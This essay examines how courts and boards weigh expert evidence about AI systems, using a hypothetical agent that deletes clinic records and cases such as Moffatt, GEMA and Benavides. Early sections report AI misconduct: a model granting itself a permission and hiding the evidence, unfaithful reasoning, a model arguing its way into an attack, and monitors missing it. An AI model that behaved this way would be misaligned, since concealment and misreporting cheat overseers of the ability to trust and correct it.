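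A model's explanation of its answer can leave out what influenced that answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints to the answers in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. In another experiment that year, an Anthropic model added two numbers by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. The model had probably learned that explanation from human writing, and the explanation had no reliable connection to the calculation.

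Mythos 5's answers about its target were unreliable in a more one-sided way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, but real programmers use these assistants just as often. In about a third, it argued that the target must be part of the exercise because the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes the conclusion. It sometimes treated the year 2026 as a sign that the setting was artificial, although the model itself had come into use in June 2026.

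All of these bad arguments supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers concluded that the model was using a form of "motivated reasoning", arguing toward the conclusion that would let it continue the task. A simpler possibility is that training on many simulated exercises taught the model to expect simulations everywhere. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know enough about the model's training to explain the behavior confidently.

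The wording of a question can also change the answer. When the institute asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often gave answers that did not match their conduct. When it asked whether the maintainer was real, only three still showed a clear gap between answers and conduct. An expert who reports what a model said about its actions should therefore state the exact question, when she asked it, and how often other wordings produced the same answer.

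### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model from its internal activity rather than from what it says. They find patterns of activity that accompany an idea, such as concealment, and check whether those patterns appear when the model acts. Some use another program to translate the activity into sentences.

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes one example, in which an early version of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released to selected organisations in April 2026, gave itself a permission it should not have had, removed the evidence and described this as innocent tidying. Internal patterns that researchers associate with concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time, and the translation program described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". This internal evidence contradicted the model's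 explanation, which neither a log nor an interview with the model could have done.

In another example, closer to the clinics' case, the model had to delete some files but had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. While it did this, a pattern labelled as guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active. Researchers chose that label after seeing which texts activate the pattern, and the same pattern might appear when a model merely reads about someone breaking a rule. The label alone therefore would not justify telling a jury that the model knew it was doing wrong. The translation program can also produce a fluent sentence that describes more than the activity contains.

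Researchers can strengthen such evidence by suppressing the pattern and checking whether the conduct changes. If the agent in the records case deleted the files in 12 of 100 normal reruns, but in only 2 of 100 with a pattern for "clutter" suppressed, the pattern would probably be part of the cause. The researchers should also suppress several unrelated patterns of similar strength, because any interference might make the agent less able to finish a task, including a deletion. A judge applying the *Daubert* factors would want to know how often the method identifies the wrong cause, and researchers cannot estimate that error rate from a few striking examples.

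The same approach gives "intent" a meaning that experts can test. If the agent deleted the records to free storage space, as someone might claim, it should leave them alone when there is plenty of space and look for another way to free space when the delete command is blocked. An expert can run both tests and report whether the agent acted as if it were trying to free space. The clinics can win a negligence claim without answering the philosophical question of whether the agent had intentions in the sense that people do, because the claim concerns what the developer and deployer did.

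An expert may also reach the right conclusion on evidence too weak to support it. Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase risk from misalignment, and that its assessment would probably have caught a consistently misaligned model. A post on Redwood Research's blog agreed with these conclusions, largely because its author already thought them likely, but argued that Anthropic's report often relied on weak evidence for the reliability of its assessment. A court would need to distinguish a correct conclusion from a well-supported one, because under Rule 702 it must decide whether the method supports the opinion, and others can't easily test an expert's prior belief.

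### When AI does the analysis

Like the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, the institute relied on a model it was also studying. It used Claude Opus 5 to simulate the tools in its replays and to classify every result. If Opus 5 tends to excuse certain conduct, that could have affected the scores of several models, including its own, though relying on it does not make the findings wrong.

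Small classification errors can change an opinion about cause. Suppose an AI classifier catches every real deletion in the clinics' reruns but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It would report about 16 deletions with the update and 8 without, so the estimated share attributable to the update would fall from 75 per cent to about half. The expert could detect such errors by having two people read a random sample of runs without knowing the classifier's results.

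AI readers can also fail to detect a bad explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. A tool that explains a failure by summarising the agent's notes could repeat the agent's mistake in more confident language.

#### Proposed Rule 707

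The US federal rules of evidence are poorly suited to such a tool's explanation when no human expert presents it. A program cannot take an oath or answer questions in court, and the hearsay rule covers only statements made by people. A judge can require proof that a process produces accurate results before accepting its output as authentic, but that requirement is less detailed than Rule 702.

Proposed Rule 707 was meant to fill this gap. The federal rules committee published a draft for comment in August 2025. The draft covered machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, and it required that evidence to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements if a human witness would have to meet them to give the same evidence. It exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

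Some critics thought the rule unnecessary because judges could already exclude unreliable output. Others feared that a rule for machine evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties to stop calling experts, leaving the other side with nobody to question. "Machine-generated" could also include a good deal of ordinary software, and people could disagree about which instruments are simple.

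In May 2026 the committee addressed the second objection by revising the proposal, which now ordinarily requires an expert. Judges still have to apply the existing rules while the committee studies the proposal further.

Requiring an expert makes sense for AI explanations because a single printout doesn't show how much they vary. Suppose the deployer runs its tool on the same log 20 times, and the tool attributes the failure to the update in 11 runs and to the deployer's instructions in the other 9. The deployer could print one of the 11 and present it as the tool's finding. An expert who had to explain the tool's reliability should disclose all 20 results and how the tool performed on logs from failures whose causes were already known. With that information, the output could support her opinion, but a court would have little reason to treat it as an opinion in its own right.

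#### Experts who use AI

Human experts also use AI to write their reports, sometimes carelessly. *Kohls v. Ellison* was a challenge to a Minnesota law against deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) meant to influence elections. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, submitted a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies AI and misinformation. The declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to help draft it and had not noticed the false citations.

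In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the whole declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one. Hancock had signed it under penalty of perjury without checking it, which destroyed his credibility with the court. She did not object to experts using AI for research, but suggested that lawyers may need to ask their witnesses whether they have used it. Hancock stood by his substantive opinions, and nobody had to show that they were wrong. The judge in the *Concord* case was more lenient about a similar error and struck only one paragraph, perhaps because the rest of that declaration did not depend on it.

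English rules may soon require expert reports to identify and explain any use of AI beyond administrative tasks such as transcription. The Civil Justice Council consulted on this requirement in 2026. The clinics' lawyers would need to know whether AI corrected the spelling or decided which of the 200 reruns counted as wrongful deletions, so "AI assisted with this report" would be too vague. If AI classified the reruns, the expert should hand over the model's name and version, the instructions she gave it, its answers and the sample she checked by hand, so that the developer's expert can repeat the count.

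## What a lay decision-maker can judge without an expert

An expert with a sound method may still have nothing useful to tell a court, because courts hear experts only on matters outside ordinary knowledge. A judge therefore has to decide which parts of a dispute about an AI system ordinary people can settle without an expert.

The leading English authority is the Court of Appeal's *R v Turner (Terence)* (1974, usually cited as 1975). Terence Turner had killed his girlfriend and argued that she had provoked him by telling him about other men. His lawyer wanted a psychiatrist to tell the jury that Turner had loved her deeply, that her confession was likely to cause an explosion of rage, and that he had grieved afterwards. The trial judge refused, and the appeal judges agreed, because jurors already knew that people in love can fly into a rage. The psychiatrist was qualified to say that Turner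 had no mental illness, but that was irrelevant to his defence.

Lord Justice Lawton explained that an expert is unnecessary if jurors can reach their own conclusion from the proven facts. In that case, scientific jargon may make their task harder, and impressive qualifications may persuade them that the expert understands ordinary behaviour better than they do. The psychiatrist's report, which relied largely on what Turner, his family and his friends had said, described Turner as even-tempered, although he had convictions for carrying an offensive weapon and for assault with intent to rob. A court that admits an unnecessary opinion may therefore also admit unproven claims.

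The same limit applies in English civil cases. In *Liddell v Middleton*, a 1996 case about a pedestrian hit by a car, Lord Justice Stuart-Smith said that trials in England are by judge and not by expert. US federal courts ask whether the testimony concerns matters "beyond the understanding of the average lay person". The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, applied this test in a lawsuit against Tesla. The American test can admit more testimony, because Rule 702 requires an expert to be helpful, not indispensable. Many American courts, for example, let psychologists explain why confident eyewitnesses are often wrong, because some of jurors' own beliefs about memory are mistaken.

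AI raises the same difficulty. Most people have used a chatbot and have some idea of how it works, but a judge cannot assume from this that jurors understand the technology.

### Opinions on the question to be decided

Courts used to stop witnesses from giving an opinion on the "ultimate issue", the question the judge or jury had to decide. The textbook chapter *Part 3 Exclusionary Rules and Exceptions* explains that in England a lawyer may ask an eyewitness whether A shot at B, but not whether A killed B. English courts relax this rule for experts.

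Rule 704 of the Federal Rules of Evidence abolished the general ban on opinions about an ultimate issue in US federal courts, though such opinions can still be excluded on other grounds. In some cases the jury could hardly reach a decision without one. In a drugs trial, for instance, a chemist has to say whether the powder was cocaine, even though that is what the prosecution must prove.

The opinion must still help the jury. The advisory committee's notes, printed in the U.S. Code (2010), use the example of a disputed will. A lawyer may not ask whether the dead man had the capacity to make a will, because the witness might have the wrong legal test in mind. The lawyer may ask whether he was able to understand what he owned, who his natural heirs were and how to divide his property sensibly. The second question addresses the same issue, but the jury can see what the witness means and apply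 the law itself.

An expert on the deleted records could say that the developer released the update without running a test that most competent developers run. If she said only that the release was "negligent", the jury would not know what standard she had used.

Rule 704 keeps one ban, which stops an expert in a criminal case from saying whether the defendant had the mental state that the crime or a defence requires. If prosecutors charged the developer's release manager with knowingly endangering patients, an expert could explain what the test results would mean to a trained reader, but could not say that the manager knew of the danger. The ban covers only defendants, so it would not stop an expert from saying what the software agent "intended". A judge could exclude that opinion only by finding it unreliable or unhelpful.

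### Too much expertise or too little

If judges treat too many questions as technical, experts end up deciding what is reasonable or fair. Words such as "safe", "adequate" and "acceptable" make this easy to miss. An engineer who says that a model is safe enough to release is judging both how often it fails, which she may have measured, and how many failures customers should have to put up with, which is not a technical question. A jury that defers to her on both lets her set the standard of care.

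If judges treat too few questions as technical, a lay decision-maker may think they understand a system because it writes fluently. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) reports that people who read a language model's explanations generally overestimated how likely its answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A juror who reads an agent's explanation of why it deleted records could likewise overestimate its accuracy and see no need for an expert.

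Both dangers can arise in one case, so it helps to divide a dispute into separate questions before asking whether each one needs an expert. Four decisions about software show which questions have required one.

| Case | What the decision-maker could judge unaided | Expert evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Whether a chatbot's statement was false and the airline careless | None mentioned in the decision |
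| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Whether the model's output matched song lyrics | None mentioned in the court's press release, which refers to published research |
| Molly Russell inquest | What a child had seen | A child psychiatrist, on its effect |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Whether the driver had looked away from the road | Engineering and safety experts on both sides |

### A chatbot's false statement

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, decided a dispute over a chatbot's answer using written submissions, emails and screenshots. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The answer was that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days. Moffatt bought tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy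 did not allow applications after travel. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $812.02, including interest and fees.

Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not need any. A screenshot proved what the chatbot had displayed, and the airline's web page showed that this information was wrong. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

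Rivers could easily decide the question of care because Air Canada hardly contested it. If the airline had shown that it tested the chatbot on 10,000 questions before launch and that this error was very hard to find, he might have needed an expert to judge whether the testing was adequate. Few experts, though, would take on a claim for $880. Cases like this will often go ahead without an expert, and they can do so fairly if the claim depends on what the system did rather than why it did it.

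### Lyrics inside a model

GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. GEMA showed that very simple prompts made ChatGPT produce complete lyrics, according to SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025). OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns and do not store copies of their training data.

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI. It compared the lyrics with the model's output and held that texts of such length and complexity could not have matched by chance. The judges relied on published computer science research for the idea that a model can contain its training data. The court treated this memorisation as copying under copyright law (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). The case is now before a higher court in Munich,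 according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

The ruling combines three questions. Anyone who can read German can see whether two sets of lyrics match. Whether a match means the model contains the lyrics is a technical question, since the program might, for example, have looked them up on the web. Whether lyrics spread across billions of numbers count as a copy is a legal question, and a computer scientist can only describe how the numbers produce the text.

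The matching was easy for the judges because GEMA got a positive result. A negative result is much harder for a lay person to interpret. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a US case brought by authors, an expert used prompts designed to force models to repeat their training data. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the expert could not get any of the models to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the authors' books. That result was meaningful because the expert knew how to push the models to repeat text. The same result from a judge typing in a few requests would have proved very little, because better prompts might have worked.

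Likewise, in the clinics' case, one log entry proves that the agent can delete live records, but only an expert can say how reassuring it is that the agent did not do so in a test.

### Whether content was safe for a child

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, took her own life in 2017. At her inquest in 2022, the coroner heard that she had saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, 2,100 of which concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. *Molly's Inquest*, a day-by-day account by the Molly Rose Foundation, the charity her family set up, records how the witnesses disagreed about those posts.

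Elizabeth Lagone, head of health and wellbeing at Instagram's owner, Meta, told the coroner that the content was safe. She thought it was safe to let people express themselves and that such posts were often a cry for help. Payne (2022) reports that she accepted that two of the posts shown to her broke Instagram's policies. Navin Venugopal, a child psychiatrist who gave expert evidence, said the material was not safe and had probably put Molly at risk. The coroner, Andrew Walker, agreed that it "was not safe" and said it should not have been available to a child.

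Lagone knew Meta's policies and the reasons for them, so she was a useful witness on both. But her statement that the posts were safe also included a claim about how such posts affect a depressed teenager, which Venugopal was better placed to assess, and a judgement about how much risk to children is worth accepting so that others can speak freely. Neither Meta's policies nor Lagone's job gave that judgement special weight.

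Walker, the coroner, looked at the posts and could see without help that they were distressing. He had good reason to hear a psychiatrist, though, because an adult's distress at a post is a poor guide to whether it contributed to a child's death. The Independent's *Molly Russell* lists no specialist in recommendation software among the witnesses, and for some questions Walker did not need one. Pinterest had sent Molly an email offering "10 depression pins you might like", and its executive Judson Hoffman admitted that the site had not been safe. But Walker could not have learned from the emails or a psychiatrist whether a different ranking system would have shown her fewer such posts.

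### Tesla's Autopilot before a jury

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 mph, dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The car had detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but gave no audible warning of them and did not brake.

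Jurors did not need an expert to conclude that McGee had been careless, because he told the police that he had dropped his phone and run the stop sign. Tesla argued that his carelessness decided the case. The claimants relied on two experts to support their argument that Autopilot's design had encouraged him to stop paying attention.

Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, used the car's logs to show that Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times in three months for inattention. McGee could restore access by stopping briefly and putting the car into park. Moore argued that a one-week ban would probably have prevented the crash. Judge Beth Bloom admitted this opinion, although he based it partly on informal conversations with Tesla owners, and let the jury decide how much weight to give it. She also let Moore say that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that the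 car should have warned McGee or braked.

Bloom excluded two of Moore's opinions. In the first, Moore said that Tesla had given drivers too little training, but he did not say what they should have been taught. In the second, he said that Tesla had exposed McGee to significant risk by letting him use "beta" software, and he thought this was self-evident. He had not explained what Tesla or other carmakers meant by "beta". Most jurors would have recognised the word and felt they understood the danger, but without that explanation, Moore's opinion would have added an expert's authority to a guess.

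The second expert, Mary Cummings, is a professor who studies the safety of autonomous systems. Tesla objected that part of her evidence only interpreted McGee's testimony, which jurors could do for themselves. Bloom admitted it because Cummings could also explain what kinds of warnings and training work. At trial Cummings told the jury that Autopilot was "defective", according to Local 10's *Expert calls Tesla Autopilot ‘defective’ in Miami federal trial* (2025). Rule 704 allows an expert to say this even though the jury had to decide whether the car was defective. Her reasons were more useful than the label because jurors could compare them with the logs and Tesla's evidence.

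Bloom checked some of the technical evidence without technical training. Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, tested whether other makers' 2019 cars would have avoided the crash. In his first tests, cars approached the back of a target in their own lane, in daylight, at 25 mph. Bloom excluded these because McGee had hit the side of a parked vehicle at night at more than twice that speed. She admitted the later tests, whose conditions were much closer to those of the crash. A lay person can often ask whether a test resembles the incident, if someone has recorded the conditions of both.

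*Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (The Daily Record, 2026) reports that the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible in August 2025 and that Judge Bloom upheld the $243 million verdict the following February. Tesla has asked an appeals court to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The verdict does not show which of the experts' opinions persuaded the jurors.

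### What consumers expect and what a safer design would cost

American courts use two main tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the **consumer-expectation test**, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a way the manufacturer could foresee. Under the **risk-benefit test**, which Florida courts call risk-utility, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

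The risk-benefit test usually needs an expert. Suppose customers use the agent for 100,000 bulk deletions a year and 0.4 per cent of them, or 400, are wrongful. A screen asking a person to confirm each deletion would stop 90 per cent of the wrongful ones, or 360. At an average loss of $5,000, it would save customers $1.8 million a year. It would cost $100,000 to build and $2 of somebody's time for each deletion, for a total of $300,000 in the first year. A juror can do this arithmetic but has no way of knowing the failure rate or how many people would click "confirm" without reading, so someone has to measure both.

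In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court reasoned that jurors can apply the consumer-expectation test without an expert because they are consumers themselves. The case concerned a car whose wheel collapsed in a collision and injured the driver's ankles. The court reserved the test for products that people know well enough from everyday life to say what minimum safety they expect. In those cases, experts may not tell jurors what an ordinary consumer would expect. For more complex design questions, such as how a wheel should behave in a particular crash, the jury must weigh risks against benefits.

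Florida draws the line differently. The claimants in *Benavides* could rely on consumer expectations without proposing a better design, so Cummings did not have to explain how Tesla's engineers should have programmed the brakes. But Bloom also cited authority requiring claimants to prove design defects through expert testimony, and she let Cummings use Tesla's advertising and public statements to show what a reasonable driver would expect. Even the simpler consumer-expectations test can therefore involve experts when a product is new and its maker has partly shaped what people expect.

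Evidence about expectations can also mislead. In a Tesla survey, nearly 7 per cent of respondents thought the name "Autopilot" meant that the car could drive itself. That is a worrying number of drivers, but the test concerns an ordinary consumer, and most respondents did not think this.

The clinics might not be able to use either test, because courts disagree about whether software is a product and often reject product claims for purely financial loss. If they could, a clinic manager would be a good witness on what customers expect from an agent that offers to tidy up old files. Most jurors would probably agree that the agent should leave current patients' files alone.

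### How jurors and judges handle experts

In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Joel Cooper and colleagues (1996) tested whether jurors follow an expert's reasoning or credentials. They showed mock jurors a video of a trial about whether industrial chemicals had made a man ill, varying the strength of the expert's credentials and the complexity of the testimony. When the testimony was simple, jurors relied mainly on its content and the credentials hardly mattered. When it was complicated, the expert with better credentials was more persuasive. Jurors seem to rely on credentials when they cannot judge the argument, so an expert with strong credentials may benefit from explaining herself badly.

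Jurors also miss some flaws in scientific work. Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Kovera and Gabriel Nuñez (2009) had 248 people eligible for jury service read about a trial in which an expert described his own study. The study was either sound or had one of three flaws: it lacked a control group, did not separate two possible causes, or left room for the experimenter to influence the results. Participants rated the sound study more highly than the one without a control group, but not more highly than the other two.

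In the records case, testing only the new model would be like running a study without a control group. Testing the two versions with different instructions would mix up the effect of the version with the effect of the instructions, which is the kind of flaw that participants failed to notice.

Cross-examination can help if the lawyer understands the science. Jacqueline Austin and Kovera (2015) found that jurors were better at recognising a missing control group when the cross-examination explained why it mattered. Calling an opposing expert may be less effective. In an experiment by Lora Levett and Kovera (2008), an opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of the first expert whether or not the first expert's study was sound. Jurors who hear two experts disagree may discount both. If one side calls more experts than the other, jurors may decide by "counting heads", a risk Bloom mentioned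 when Tesla complained that Moore and Cummings would repeat each other.

Judges are not clearly better than other lay people at evaluating scientific evidence. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 American state judges about the *Daubert* factors. Most understood peer review and general acceptance, but only about one in twenty clearly understood what it means for a theory to be testable or what an error rate is. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave 144 Florida judges descriptions of a study, some with serious flaws and some without. The flaws did not reliably affect whether the judges would admit the study.

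These experiments are limited because mock jurors usually decide alone, from a short summary, and most of the evidence concerned psychology or medicine. Shari Diamond and colleagues recorded the deliberations of 50 real civil juries in Arizona and found that jurors discussed and questioned the content of expert testimony rather than just deferring to the witness. The experiments are better evidence about which mistakes jurors make than about how often real juries reach the wrong result. They support, as a modest precaution, the view that an expert on an AI system should explain what comparisons she made and that a lawyer who has had technical advice should ask her about them.

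### The four statements about the deleted records

The four statements from the clinics' dispute need different kinds of evidence.

| Statement | Fact witness | Expert | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log contains a deletion command that the agent issued | **Enough**, if nobody disputes the log | Only if someone says the log is wrong or another user sent the command | Decides whether to believe the witness |
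| The update made such deletions more likely | Can say when the update arrived and what else changed | **Needed** | Chooses between competing experts |
| Normal testing would have caught the fault | Can say which tests the developer ran | **Needed**, on what others do and what the tests would detect | Chooses between competing experts |
| Releasing the update was unreasonable | Can say what managers knew and when | Can supply the risks and the cost of avoiding them | **Decides alone** |

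The first statement can come to require an expert during a trial. If the deployer claims that a receptionist sent the command from her own account, the log still shows a command, but someone has to explain how the software records who sent it.

The second and third still leave questions for the decision-maker to judge. A judge who cannot rerun a model can ask both experts whether they used Thursday's instructions, just as Bloom compared Harrington's tests with the crash. An expert can measure how much the update raised the risk more reliably than she can explain what happened inside the model, so a judge can also ask which of the two she is claiming to do.

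The fourth is for the judge or jury to decide, but they may not be able to do so without the third. In many professional negligence cases, American courts require expert evidence of normal practice before a jury may find that the defendant fell below it. They make an exception for mistakes that anyone can recognise, such as a surgeon leaving a sponge inside a patient. The clinics could argue that this exception applied if the developer had released the update without testing it, but if the developer ran 30 tests and left out another, the jury would need to know why the missing test mattered.

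### An audit committee reading a conclusion

The audit committee of the developer's board is in a similar position to a jury, but has no judge to exclude unhelpful opinions. Suppose an auditor reports that "pre-release testing of the update was adequate".

The committee can check much of this without an expert. It can find out whether the auditor examined the version the company released on Monday or an earlier one, and whether the auditor saw test results or only the written procedure. It can also compare the test conditions with how customers use the agent. For example, a director who has never trained a model can notice that every test used an empty database.

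Other parts look simple but are not. The report might state that the agent completed 200 test runs without a wrongful deletion. That sounds reassuring, but a model that wrongly deletes records in 40 of every 10,000 runs has about a 45 per cent chance of passing:

$$(1 - 0.004)^{200} \approx 0.45$$

The testers would have needed about 750 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such deletion. The committee should therefore ask the auditor, or an adviser of its own, how rare a fault the tests could have detected.

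What counts as "adequate" also depends on how many wrongful deletions the company is prepared to risk, and the auditor should not decide that for the board. The committee could set a limit before the audit, for example 5 in 10,000, and ask whether the tests could have shown that the update met it. The auditor would then answer a technical question, and the directors would be responsible for the limit.
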